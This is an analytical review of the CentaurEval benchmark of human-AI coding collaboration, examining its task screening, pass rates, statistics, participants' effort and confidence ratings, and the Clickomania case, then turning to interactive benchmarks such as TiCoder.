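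Screening is still a sensible way to study what people add on tasks where AI fails, because researchers first have to find those tasks. The resulting estimate applies only to the selected tasks and can't show how much of a programmer's ordinary work is like them.

### No equal test for people alone

Luo and colleagues did not test the person's side in a comparable way. They gave δ no value and did not require that unaided programmers fail or struggle with a template before accepting it. The experts did look for signs that a task needed collaboration, but their two criteria were that the solver must interpret the requirements and must understand the business context. Both criteria concern barriers for the AI and don't measure how much a person would gain from its help.

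The later experiment with participants can support the second condition on average, but it can't identify which templates meet it. Each of the 45 participants did two tasks alone and two with Copilot, which makes 90 attempts alone and 90 with Copilot, or two of each per template. If nobody solved a template alone and one of two people solved it with Copilot, the difference could easily be luck.

In their abstract, Luo and colleagues describe the templates as intractable for standalone language models or humans. This overstates the difficulty for humans, because people working without AI passed nearly a fifth of all their tasks and more than a third of the easy ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Luo and colleagues call manual solutions "suboptimal", which fits the results better.

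Whether a task needs an AI also depends on the person's experience and the time limit. Luo and colleagues explain that participants often failed because they had to interpret the requirements, plan a solution and write the code within 60 minutes. Some also didn't know the algorithm they needed. With three hours, or with engineers who use that algorithm every week, the solo score would probably rise and the team's advantage might shrink. Real work has time limits too, so this doesn't invalidate the design.

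### Clear requirements that need interpretation

The experts judged each instance on four criteria, all of which it had to meet. One was clarity, which meant the description had to state the objective unambiguously and include all the necessary background, assumptions and constraints. Another was that solving the task had to require "meaningful interpretation" of ambiguous or complex requirements.

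These two criteria are in tension, because a description that clearly states every constraint leaves little to interpret. Both could hold if "complex" means that the specification is complete and unambiguous but scattered across a long text, a diagram and some old code. That reading would fit the verbose descriptions, but not the templates whose requirements Luo and colleagues left vague on purpose, unless clarity meant only that a careful reader could eventually find the answer.

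The experts applied the criteria consistently. On a sample of 90 instances, Luo and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was 0.93 for clarity and 0.91 for the need for collaboration. These figures don't show that the criteria are compatible, because two people can agree closely while sharing the same loose reading of a rule.

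The tension arises because scoring is automated. The hidden tests accept only one behaviour, so if a requirement had two equally reasonable meanings, solvers could fail just by guessing wrong. A fair task must contain enough information to determine which meaning is right. In the Clickomania task, for instance, the missing rule is in the legacy code.

In real projects, programmers often need information that isn't written down, such as which customers matter most, and they can ask the client for it. In a fairly designed CentaurEval task, the person and the AI have the same files, and the person has no private knowledge that the AI would need. The person's advantage is in reading those files better, which a better model could eliminate.

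### How long a task stays necessary

Luo and colleagues concede that whether a task needs a person depends on the model. A task that needed one when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 may not when the agent runs on a successor. In the first version of their paper, they promised to test new models every quarter until October 2026 and to keep the fixed set of tasks up to date.

CentaurEval appears to have no scores for models released in 2026. The ICML version of the paper still reports the original five models, which Luo and colleagues chose from those available in Copilot in July 2025. Testing newer models looks feasible because the benchmark's software works through Copilot, which GitHub has since evaluated with models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GitHub used other benchmarks for this, such as the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

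Recent progress by AI agents suggests that many of the templates might no longer pass the screening, which removes a template once the baseline model solves more than one instance in 20. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

The two kinds of task are not directly comparable. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to give an agent and presumably favoured ones they expected it to complete, while Luo and colleagues kept only tasks that agents failed. An agent that scores 46% on OpenAI's tasks could therefore score much lower on CentaurEval's.

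Progress has also been uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved complex code for inference (running finished models). Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. CentaurEval's templates would probably also stop needing a person one by one, rather than all at once.

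Of these barriers, verbose wording looks the least likely to last, since it only hides information already in the text. Missing information may last longer. *Hil-bench (human-in-loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether coding agents know when to ask for help. According to its abstract, leading agents solve complex tasks when given full context but "collapse" when the specification is incomplete or ambiguous. The abstract attributes this to poor judgement about when to ask, rather than to a lack of ability. If so, the collaboration-necessary tasks that last longest would be those where the person knows something that the files don't contain.

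The meaning of a team's score changes in stages as the AI improves. If a new agent alone passed 10% of CentaurEval's tasks, many templates would fail the screening, but people alone would still do better, at about 19%, so synergy would still equal augmentation. If the agent passed 40%, it would outperform people alone, and a team would have to pass more than 40% to show any synergy. The 31% that teams achieved with Claude Sonnet 4 would be well below that threshold, although teams using the new agent would presumably score higher.

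Luo and colleagues could replace each expired template with one that the newest models fail. The tasks would then still need both a person and an AI, but the AI-alone score would stay near zero however good the models became, and team scores from different years would come from different tasks. A fixed set lets researchers track progress, but more and more of its tasks stop needing a person. Keeping the original 450 tasks alongside a regularly screened set would let them track progress and still have tasks that need a person, but they would have to recruit new participants each time the screened set changed.

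## CentaurEval's four levels of human intervention and their pass rates

Luo and colleagues had people, agents and teams attempt tasks from the same 45 templates under four conditions:

- Person alone: participants write the program in VS Code without Copilot.
- Agent alone: Copilot receives the task description and works without human input. The benchmark's software feeds the results of the visible tests back to it, and it can retry up to 25 times.
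- Agent with procedural fixes: a researcher repairs faults in the agent's working environment but gives no help with the logic or the meaning of the task.
- Team: participants use Copilot however they like.

They call these four levels of human intervention. Strictly, there are three levels of intervention in an AI's work and one baseline without AI.

### What the researcher may fix

The protocol for procedural fixes allows the researcher to:

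- rerun a command in the right software environment if the agent used the wrong one
- install a library that the agent listed as a requirement but that did not install automatically
- grant a missing permission, such as permission to run a script
- move a network service to a free port if the agent chose a busy one
- set an environment variable, such as the location of the data folder, that the task's setup should have supplied

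If the agent forgot to list a library, the researcher must let the program fail. Applying these rules still takes judgement. For example, an agent that runs a command in the wrong environment has arguably made a mistake that a programmer would expect it to notice. The condition is therefore a little generous to the agent, which suits its purpose because Luo and colleagues want to know how well the agent would do if only its reasoning limited it.

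### The participants and their tasks

The 45 participants were students or recent graduates in computer science and related subjects, aged 19 to 26. Just over half were at undergraduate level, and on average they had done about 1.5 internships. Luo and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts and university forums, looking for people with at least two years of programming experience who used AI coding tools at least three times a week. They call the participants "expert users", which fits their familiarity with the tools better than their professional experience. All the participants were East Asian, and Luo and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to industry professionals or other ethnic groups.

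Each participant did four tasks, two alone and two with Copilot, and had an hour for each. They did the tasks in two sessions 24 hours apart and received $40 for completing the study. The order of tasks and conditions varied between participants, and each template appeared equally often with and without Copilot.

About 84% of the participants used language models for coding every day, so when working alone they may have done worse than equally able programmers who seldom use AI, which would exaggerate the benefit of Copilot. Luo and colleagues reply that students often write code unaided in exams and practice problems, which should limit the effect. Participants may also have secretly used AI when working alone, which would raise the solo score and make Copilot look less useful than it was. They worked in a browser, and removing Copilot does not stop anyone from opening a chatbot in another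 window. The researchers kept activity logs and spot-checked them, but such logs might not reveal a chatbot on another screen.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the main agent and the only model that participants used, so the result for teams applies to one model only.

### The results

| Condition | Passes | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval | Test cases passed | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
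| Person alone | 17 of 90 | 18.89% | 12.1–28.2% | 33.5% | 0 |
| Agent alone | 3 of 450 | 0.67% | 0.2–1.9% | 19.2% | 0.50 million |
| Agent with procedural fixes | 13 of 450 | 2.89% | 1.7–4.9% | 30.1% | 0.52 million |
| Team | 28 of 90 | 31.11% | 22.5–41.3% | 50.3% | 2.20 million |

(The numbers of passes follow from the published percentages. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

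The team outperformed people alone by 12.2 percentage points, which is both the augmentation and the synergy here. Of the comparisons that involve people, this one is the best controlled, because the same participants worked under both conditions with the same time limit.

Teams scored 30.4 points above the agent alone. That difference includes everything a person adds, from correcting a file permission to choosing the algorithm. Procedural fixes added only 2.2 points, and the person's other contributions account for the remaining 28.2.

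The fixes raised Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate by only 2.2 percentage points, but they more than quadrupled its passes, from 3 to 13. Some of its failures therefore probably came from its working environment rather than from weak reasoning. The fixes also raised the share of test cases it passed from 19% to 30%. Even with the fixes, none of the five models passed more than 2.89% of tasks on its first attempt, and GPT-4o passed none.

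People and agents worked on different instances, which complicates comparisons between them. Experts had checked the agents' instances but could not check the participants' newly generated ones beforehand, so a few of those may have been unfair or unusually hard. This can hardly explain a gap of 28 points, particularly as faulty instances would have lowered the team's score. It also should not favour either of the two conditions with participants, because both used newly generated instances.

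### Almost right and completely right

The agent comes much closer to people when measured by test cases passed rather than whole tasks passed. With procedural fixes, it passed 30.1% of test cases, close to the 33.5% that people passed alone. On medium tasks it did slightly better than people, with 29.2% against 27.5%. But people alone passed whole tasks at more than six times the agent's rate.

Under the pass rule, a program that handles nine cases out of ten counts as a failure. The agent with fixes often produced programs that partly worked, but they seldom passed every test. People's programs tended either to pass every test or to fail most of them. The strict measure is more relevant to a client who needs working software. But even with a pass rate of nearly zero, the agent's code may still have been useful to a programmer who could find and correct the remaining faults.

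Teams did best on both measures. Their programs passed 50.3% of test cases, 16.7 percentage points more than programs written by people alone, so the teams' advantage does not depend on the all-or-nothing rule.

### How strong the evidence for the 12-point gain is

Teams and people alone each made 90 attempts, and teams passed 11 more. Luo and colleagues test the difference with a two-sided paired sign test and report p = 0.00739. A sign test counts how many pairs of results improved and how many got worse, ignoring ties, and calculates how often coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven.

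They report the p-value without these counts, but 13 gains and 2 losses would produce it exactly:

p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105) / 2¹⁵ = 242 / 32,768 = 0.00739

The numbers in brackets are how many ways 15 coin tosses can give zero, one or two tails. Multiplying by two includes equally uneven splits in the other direction. Thirteen gains minus two losses also matches the 11 extra passes. This is a reconstruction, and it doesn't show what formed a pair. If each pair was one participant's results with and without Copilot, 13 people would have passed more tasks with it, two would have passed fewer and 30 would have passed the same number.

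On that reading, the average gain has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20 points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The p-value also depends on few results. If two of the 13 gains had been losses, it would have been 0.12, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The p-value also depends on how the attempts are paired. Comparing 17 of 90 with 28 of 90 as if every attempt came from a different person gives a p-value of about 0.06. But attempts by the same person are not independent, because a strong programmer is more likely to pass both tasks in a condition. A paired test can make use of this dependence by comparing each participant's results across conditions. If each participant forms one pair, nobody is counted twice. If the researchers instead formed 90 pairs of individual tasks, each person contributed two pairs, and the p-value could be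 too low.

The published confidence intervals for the separate pass rates do not appear to account for this dependence. They match the Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages, applied to 90 independent attempts. Two attempts by one person usually provide less information than one attempt each by two people, so accurate intervals would probably be somewhat wider.

### Easy, medium and hard tasks

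| Difficulty | Person alone | Agent alone | Agent with procedural fixes | Team | Team's gain over person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.7% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 43.3% | 6.7 points |
| Medium | 13.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 26.7% | 13.3 points |
| Hard | 6.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 23.3% | 16.7 points |

Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration between people and AI helps most on the hardest tasks. They suggest that people can often solve the core of an easy task themselves, so the AI mainly speeds up the coding. On harder tasks, the person settles what the task means and the AI improves the approach.

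The explanation is plausible, but the trend behind it is weak. Each percentage for people or teams comes from only 30 attempts. Teams passed two more easy tasks than people alone, four more medium ones and five more hard ones. Chance could easily produce the difference between two and five. The share of test cases passed does not follow this trend, since it rose most on medium tasks (23.3 points), followed by hard tasks (16.5) and easy ones (10.4).

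The team's pass rate fell by almost half between easy and hard tasks, although the paper describes the team's performance as stable across difficulty levels. The pass rate of people working alone fell by more than four-fifths.

The gain was similar in the three professional tracks, at 10 points in software development and 13.3 in both machine learning and data science, so one unusual set of tasks did not produce the whole effect. But 30 attempts per condition in each track are too few to show whether one profession benefits more than another.

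### Why the agent seems to take an hour

In the main results, the agent alone averaged 3,576 seconds per task, but it actually stopped after about 216 seconds in software development, 203 in machine learning and 233 in data science. The reported average is higher because the scoring rule counts every failure as an hour (3,600 seconds), however soon the attempt ended. The agent failed 447 of its 450 attempts, and 447 × 3,600 / 450 = 3,576.

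Comparisons of problem-solving programs often use this kind of penalty, because otherwise a program could look fast by giving up immediately. But the resulting figure mixes speed with success, and when nearly every attempt fails, it contains almost no information about speed.

The same rule exaggerates the time that teams saved. With the penalty, the average was 3,203 seconds for people alone and 2,791 for teams, a saving of almost seven minutes. Without it, the averages across the three tracks were about 2,787 and 2,590 seconds, a saving of just over three minutes. Much of the published improvement in speed therefore comes from counting the teams' higher pass rate a second time.

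The average time of successful attempts can also be calculated from the penalised averages. In the solo condition, the 73 failures add 3,600 seconds each to the total, and dividing the remaining time among the 17 passes gives about 25 minutes each. The same calculation gives about 17 minutes for teams, so teams seem to have been considerably faster when they succeeded. This does not mean that Copilot saved eight minutes on the same task, since the two groups of successes came from different tasks.

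Successful attempts took almost exactly the same time at every level of difficulty, about 1,500 seconds for people alone and 1,000 for teams. This is surprising, because the levels are partly defined by how long an expert would need. It could be a coincidence, as there were only two solo passes on hard tasks, but it is a reason to treat the timing results with some caution until the individual times are available.

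An employer may find the total human time per successful program more useful than either average. Counting failed attempts, people working alone spent about 4.1 hours per task passed, and teams spent about 2.3 hours. Teams needed less time per pass mostly because they passed more often; the time per attempt hardly changed.

### Whether the agent just needed more attempts

Teams used 2.20 million tokens per attempt, more than four times as many as the agent alone, so part of their advantage could come from more computation rather than human judgement.

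Luo and colleagues have some evidence against this. They also let Claude Sonnet 4 attempt each fixed task ten times and counted a success if any attempt passed. At half a million tokens each, ten attempts would use about five million, more than twice as much as a team. The agent solved 3.11% of the tasks this way. (Their breakdown by difficulty implies 3.56%, a difference of two tasks.) With procedural fixes, ten attempts solved 4.22%. Both rates are far below the team's 31.11%.

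However, a fresh attempt doesn't build on the previous one, so an agent that misunderstands the requirements may repeat the mistake in all ten attempts. A person working with the agent can look at the first program, notice that it will be too slow and ask for another approach. The agent alone also had little opportunity to use more tokens on a promising attempt, because its run ended once the program passed the visible tests.

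A better control would be an agent that works for as long as a team does. After each version of the program, an automatic message could prompt it to reread the requirements, question its assumptions and test the program on larger inputs. The message would be the same for every task, so it could contain no human insight into any of them. If this agent passed 20% of the tasks, much of what seems to be human judgement would be persistence. If its pass rate stayed near 3%, the evidence that the person contributes would be much stronger.

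This problem affects only comparisons with the agent. It does not weaken the 12.2-point gain over people alone, because that comparison tests the effect of giving people access to the AI's computing.

### The gap between fixing a permission and working together

CentaurEval does not test any level of intervention between procedural fixes and free collaboration. At such a level, a person might answer one question from the agent, restate the task more plainly, name a suitable algorithm or review a finished program. Any one of these might account for most of the 28-point difference, or none might be enough without the others.

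In the palindrome task, an agent that checks a billion numbers one by one might only need to be told to generate the palindromes directly. Giving that hint takes a few seconds, while participants in teams spent about 43 minutes on each task. If brief hints worked as well on other tasks, one programmer could supervise many agents. Other benchmarks test this possibility more directly by limiting human input.

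Free collaboration also lets participants decide how much to leave to the AI, so 31.11% is an average over very different ways of working. The logs include participants who did too little. Some accepted the AI's mistaken reading of a task, such as its use of a slow search from the legacy code. Others had sound ideas but let the AI pursue a wrong approach for more than 40 minutes before they checked it. Teams failed 62 of their 90 attempts, and better habits might have prevented some of these failures. The experiment measures how well these participants used Copilot, and the same people might do much better with training.

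### Synergy on average and tasks that neither can solve alone

Teams in CentaurEval passed 31.11% of tasks, more than would be possible if a person and an agent each wrote a program separately and someone always picked the right one. Because the agent's score is so low, that method would pass at most 18.89% + 0.67% = 19.56% of tasks, even if the person and the agent never passed the same task. With the agent's score after procedural fixes, the limit would be 21.78%.

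These limits are estimates, and the solo score in particular could be several points too low. Still, the result suggests that the teams did more than choose between two finished programs, and that working together produced passes that separate work would not have produced within the hour. The cause may have been joint reasoning, or the AI may simply have written the code quickly enough for people to finish what they already knew how to do. Both count as synergy, and the pass rates cannot distinguish them.

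Luo and colleagues make the stronger claim that collaboration solves "tasks that neither humans nor LLMs can solve alone". An average pass rate cannot establish this, because the claim is about particular tasks. People working alone passed 17 attempts, and each template had only two solo attempts, so at least one person working alone solved each of at least nine of the 45 templates.

Based on the published totals, between 2 and 24 templates were passed by a team but by nobody working alone. The minimum comes from the hard tasks, where the seven team passes must have involved at least four templates and the two solo passes at most two. The totals for easy and medium tasks do not raise this minimum. The maximum assumes the most favourable spread of passes across templates at all three difficulty levels. Results for each template would give the exact number.

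Even then, two failures are weak evidence that people cannot solve a task. If 60% of participants could pass a template alone, two randomly chosen participants would both fail 16% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, two failures are compatible with a solo pass rate as high as 78%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 5%, researchers would need 59 failed solo attempts on that template and no passes.

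This would be expensive but not unreasonable. Participants received about $10 per task, so 59 attempts would cost roughly $590 in pay, compared with about $1,800 for all the participants in the original study. Researchers could start with the few hard templates that only teams passed, and give new teams the same instances to check whether the earlier passes were luck.

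## What CentaurEval's participants reported about effort, confidence and the AI's role

Because pass rates don't measure how hard the work felt or whose ideas led to the solution, Luo and colleagues gave the 45 participants a questionnaire after their last task. Participants felt much more confident with Copilot, but on average found the work only slightly easier. Many said that the AI had suggested strategies as well as writing code, and Luo and colleagues conclude that AI has become a "co-reasoning partner".

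### The ratings and how they changed

Participants rated their mental effort and their confidence in their solutions from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), once for the two tasks they did alone and once for the two they did with Copilot. They had up to a day to respond, and the two sessions were 24 hours apart, so some people were recalling work from a day or two earlier. The two effort ratings were also side by side on the form, so participants could easily answer from a general opinion of AI tools rather than from memory.

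| | Average change with Copilot | Standard deviation | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +1.60 | 0.75 | 1.37 to 1.83 |
| Mental ease | +0.51 | 1.66 | 0.01 to 1.01 |

Mental ease is the effort rating for working alone minus the rating for working with Copilot, so a positive number means that Copilot made the work feel easier. The intervals come from the usual formula for an average, which for 45 people is:

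average ± 2.015 × standard deviation / √45

The interval for ease barely excludes zero. If one participant had rated the change a single point lower, it could have included zero.

The wide spread in ease matters more than the small average change. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, about half the participants found the work easier with Copilot, a quarter noticed no difference and a quarter found it harder. Some of this spread may come from the tasks. Each person did different tasks with and without Copilot, and someone who got the harder ones with Copilot would probably report more effort. The rest may reflect how people used the AI.

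Luo and colleagues describe a "cognitive shift", in which confidence rose without a proportional fall in effort. But a point of confidence and a point of effort are not comparable units, so there is no reason to expect the two to change in proportion. A safer conclusion is that participants largely agreed about confidence and disagreed about effort.

### Confidence after failed attempts

Because the ratings are whole numbers, the average and standard deviation for confidence are possible only if at least 38 of the 45 participants reported a rise. Participants working with Copilot passed 28 of their 90 attempts, so at least 17 of them passed neither of their tasks. At least ten people therefore failed both tasks with Copilot and still said they were more confident with it.

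This is a reason not to treat confidence as a sign of correct code. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on how people oversee coding agents, cites earlier evidence that developers can struggle to tell correct AI output from incorrect while remaining confident in their judgement. CentaurEval's results do not prove overconfidence, though. Someone who felt sure they had failed alone might have moved only from 1 to 2, and the teams' programs did pass more of the individual test cases.

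Participants may also have known their scores when they rated their confidence, since a later question asks whether the score report accurately reflected their performance. If so, their confidence ratings partly reflect those scores. To find out how well people judge their own code, researchers could ask after each submission, before showing any score, how likely the program is to pass. Confidence is well founded if, for example, programs given a 70% chance of passing do pass about 70% of the time.

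### What one effort rating leaves out

"Mental effort" can mean how hard someone is thinking at a typical moment, or all the thinking a task takes from start to finish. The two can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, a programmer's effort at any moment has a score from 1 to 5, and total effort is that score multiplied by the minutes spent:

| | Writing code | Checking code | Total effort | Effort per minute |
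|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30 minutes at 3 | 15 minutes at 4 | 150 | 3.3 |
| With AI | 10 minutes at 2 | 30 minutes at 4 | 140 | 3.5 |

The programmer could truthfully say that the AI reduced the effort, because total effort fell, or that it increased the effort, because each minute was harder on average. Neither answer would show that checking took twice as much effort as before.

People's answers seem to follow effort per minute more closely than total effort, even when the question asks for the total. In *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018), 401 people added numbers in their heads for five to nine blocks of about a minute each. They rated their current effort after every block and, a few minutes after the task, their "total amount of mental effort". These later ratings correlated strongly with average effort during the task (0.77), effort in the most demanding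 block (0.71) and effort in the last block (0.66), but hardly at all with the length of the task (−0.03).

Those tasks lasted minutes, while CentaurEval's lasted up to an hour, so the pattern may not carry over exactly. If it does, the 0.51-point change mostly means that the work felt a little less intense. In CentaurEval, that is close to a fall in total effort, because participants spent about 43 minutes per task with Copilot and 46 without it. The distinction between intensity and total effort would matter much more in a job where AI cut the time in half.

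Memory can also distort the comparison. Schmeck, Opfermann and colleagues (2014) asked people to rate their effort after each of six problems and again at the end. The final rating was higher than the average of the six, and the more complex problems seemed to predict it best. *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* (2012) reports a similar difference for a series of complex tasks, but not for simple ones. If Copilot made the tasks feel simpler, this effect would raise the solo rating more than the Copilot rating and exaggerate how much easier Copilot made the work. The 2012 paper recommends asking after every task, which would have added only four short questions to CentaurEval.

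How well people think they did can change how much effort they report. *Comparing Mental Effort, Difficulty, and Confidence Appraisals in Problem-Solving* (Hoch, Sidi and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which researchers told people at random that they had done well or badly. Those told they had done well reported less effort, whatever their actual performance. CentaurEval's teams passed more tasks than people working alone, so participants who knew this may have remembered the work with Copilot as easier than it was.

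Hoch and colleagues also distinguish the effort a task demands from the effort a person chooses to put in. A lower rating with Copilot could mean that the AI took over tedious work, or that the participant stopped thinking carefully. CentaurEval's question does not separate these explanations, though only the second would worry an employer.

Developers outside the experiment often say their effort has moved from writing code to checking it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 72% said agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks. But 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and almost as many said the same about tracking an agent's changes across files and sessions. A participant interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said writing code had become effortless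 while reviewing it took a lot of effort, "so the effort point changed." Engineers in the longitudinal study *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) also described moving from producing code to supervising it.

These are users' own reports, and they don't measure how demanding the same people found reviewing a colleague's code before agents arrived, but they fit CentaurEval's mixed ratings. Copilot would probably be a relief to a participant who dislikes writing repetitive code, though it might tire one who dislikes reading unfamiliar code.

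### The Clickomania case

Luo and colleagues describe one attempt at the Clickomania task in detail to show how a person and an AI can reason together. A program had to remove matching pairs of tiles from a grid. After each removal, the remaining tiles shifted as if pulled by gravity, which could create new pairs. The program had to finish within a time limit but did not have to find the best sequence of moves.

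The task contained two of the benchmark's barriers. The instructions did not specify what happens when a column becomes empty, only that gravity works as it does in an old prototype included with the task. The solver had to infer from the prototype's code that the neighbouring columns close the gap. Reusing the prototype's search would not work, however, because it tried possible sequences of moves by brute force and was far too slow for the real data.

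The participant first let the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, try alone. It copied the brute-force search and ran out of time. It also didn't work out the column rule, so its program failed on some unusual boards.

After some discussion with the agent, the participant told it to ignore the old search and use a greedy strategy, which takes any available move without looking ahead. The program would scan the board, remove the first pair it found and start again, until no pairs remained. This was the right direction because the task did not ask for the best sequence. But the program was still too slow because it rescanned the whole board after every removal. On a board of 100 by 100 tiles, it might remove 5,000 pairs and check up to 10,000 positions each time, for a total of up to 50 million checks.

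The agent then suggested keeping a queue of places where a pair might be. After a removal, the program would add to the queue only the rows and columns that the shift had affected. The participant agreed, and the agent wrote about 200 lines of code, including the fiddly calculations of where each tile lands. The participant reviewed the program, found most of the remaining bugs and adjusted some settings, while the agent made most of the corrections. The final version passed every test.

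The participant wrote to the agent mainly in Chinese, his native language, although his English was very good. According to Luo and colleagues, he did this to reduce his mental load during the difficult reasoning. Explaining things to an AI is part of the effort of working with it.

The participant rejected a misleading example and chose a workable strategy, and the agent found a way to make that strategy fast. But the published account is a translated summary of one attempt, which Luo and colleagues selected because it fits their argument. It also leaves unclear whether the participant or the agent worked out the column rule, the one detail of the task that was deliberately hidden.

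It also does not show that either contribution needed this particular partner. Keeping a queue of places to recheck is a standard programming technique, and another participant might have thought of it without help. The agent might have found the whole solution after any message telling it to abandon the old search. Researchers could send the participant's instruction to 50 fresh copies of the agent and count how many propose the queue and pass.

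### Whether the AI was a co-reasoning partner

Luo and colleagues mean by "co-reasoning" that the decisive idea can come from either the person or the AI. For wider evidence than the Clickomania case, they asked participants to tick the roles that the AI had played. They then compared the 15 best performers with the whole group. Subtracting those 15 gives the figures for everyone else:

| Role of the AI | 15 best performers | Other 30 participants |
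|---|---|---|
| Exploring different strategies | 14 (93%) | 22 (73%) |
| Suggesting a fundamentally different approach | 12 (80%) | 11 (37%) |
| Explaining concepts or design trade-offs | 10 (67%) | 23 (77%) |
| Writing repetitive code | 15 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| Writing a well-defined function | 13 (87%) | 26 (87%) |
| Finding errors | 15 (100%) | 26 (87%) |
| Restructuring or optimising code | 6 (40%) | 23 (77%) |

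The answers show that participants used the AI for more than typing code. Four in five explored strategies with it, and about half said it had suggested a fundamentally different approach. The question asked only about suggestions, so a participant could have ticked the box for an idea they rejected. This makes the finding weaker than the statement by Luo and colleagues that 51% "adopted" such an approach. The category is also broad, since it includes switching to a different key library as well as changing the algorithm.

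The most striking difference is that 12 of the 15 best performers said the AI had suggested a fundamentally different approach, compared with 11 of the other 30. If this role were unrelated to performance, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. However, the questionnaire listed seven roles, so the chance of finding such a gap in at least one of them could be as high as 7% even if none were related to performance.

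Even if the association is real, it doesn't show that the AI's suggestions caused the success. Strong programmers may be more likely to ask for alternatives and better at recognising a good one. They might have done just as well without the suggestion. Memory could also produce the association, because participants may be more likely to remember a suggestion if their program passed.

Luo and colleagues also don't explain how they ranked the participants, which affects how the table should be explained. If the ranking used only the Copilot tasks, a lucky suggestion on one task could have put someone in the top 15. If it included the solo tasks, the top group would contain more people who are good programmers with or without AI.

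In the last row, only 40% of the best performers used the AI to restructure or optimise code, compared with 77% of the others. People whose programs were too slow or too messy had more need to ask, which is a likelier explanation than that asking made them perform worse. The need for help may have shaped the other answers too, so reading the table causally is risky.

An experiment could test whether the AI's suggestions help. On a random half of the tasks, the AI would propose a different approach before writing any code, and on the rest it would only follow the participant's instructions. A higher pass rate with the proposals would be evidence that they help, and that evidence wouldn't depend on what participants remembered.

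Luo and colleagues also cite the trust ratings as support. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave an average of 4.09 for trusting the AI's code and 4.22 for finding its explanations reliable. The two ratings were strongly correlated, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that people trusted the AI's reasoning as much as its output. But anyone with a generally good opinion of AI would rate both highly, and the study recruited only regular users of AI coding tools. Trust is also a poor measure of whether the AI's reasoning was sound, especially when more than two-thirds of the teams' attempts failed. Counting how often participants accepted correct suggestions and rejected wrong ones would be more informative.

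In CentaurEval, the AI sometimes contributed ideas that mattered, and many participants asked it for them. The study can't support the broader claim that language models are "no longer" just tools for carrying out instructions, because that would be a change over time. It tested participants with one model and had no earlier group to compare them with.

The claim must also be consistent with the finding that the same model almost always failed alone, which Luo and colleagues attribute to weak higher-order reasoning. The Clickomania case suggests how both could be true. The agent was bad at deciding which parts of the material to trust, but good at improving a strategy that someone else had chosen. It could therefore be a useful partner in some kinds of reasoning while hindering others.

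### When the person stops checking

In the failed collaborations, some participants accepted the AI's misreading of the task, while others had sound ideas but let the AI continue with a wrong approach for too long. Neither mistake takes much thought, so an attempt could feel easy because the participant was not doing the checking the task required. This makes the effort ratings harder to interpret. Each participant also gave a single effort rating for both Copilot tasks, so the ratings do not show whether the failed attempts felt easier.

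Preventing the two failures also takes different habits. Checking the code earlier would help a participant who already has the right idea, but would do little for one who shares the AI's misunderstanding, because the code would appear to do what that participant intended. That participant would benefit more from reading the requirements and writing down their own interpretation before seeing the AI's. Luo and colleagues do not report how often each pattern occurred, so it is unclear which habit would have prevented more of the 62 failed attempts.

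## Benchmarks that give an agent limited human input

Several benchmarks limit the person to confirming a test, answering a question or commenting on a failed attempt. This help falls between CentaurEval's procedural fixes and free collaboration. Limiting the help makes it easier to see what the agent was missing. Many of these benchmarks use a language model in place of the person.

### Confirming or rejecting a test

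TiCoder needs the least human input. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way to find out what a programmer means by a vague request. Suppose the programmer wants a function that accepts two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The AI writes several programs, some of which wrongly accept three runs. It also writes tests and uses one to ask the programmer whether "aa_bb_cc" should be accepted. The programmer says no, and TiCoder discards every program that accepts it.

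TiCoder chooses the test that splits the remaining programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. If five of ten programs pass, the score is 1, and either answer removes five programs. If nine pass, the score is 1/9, and one of the two answers would remove only one program.

Fifteen programmers from industry and academia each tried three versions. For each task, they had to decide which of the AI's programs, if any, was correct. One version showed five programs and no tests. In another, the programmers first confirmed or rejected two tests, and in the third they filled in the correct output for the same tests.

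| | No tests | Confirm or reject | Fill in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Self-reported load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

Only the confirm-or-reject version significantly improved correctness. Both versions with tests significantly reduced cognitive load, which Fakhoury and colleagues measured with five NASA-TLX questions after each task. The differences in time were not significant.

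The lower load may not be due to the tests alone. The researchers selected tests that would remove one or two of the five programs, so participants who answered correctly also had fewer programs to read. A version of the study that removed the same programs without showing tests would separate the two effects. Participants also could not edit the code, so the study covers choosing a program rather than writing one.

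For a larger trial, Fakhoury and colleagues simulated the user with each problem's reference solution, so the answers were always correct. They ran seven models on 591 short Python problems. Across the published results, confirming or rejecting one test raised the share of problems solved by an average of 15 percentage points, and doing so for five tests raised it by 26. The abstract reports a gain of about 46 points, but the gain in the published results averages only 34, even when the simulated user also corrects wrong outputs.

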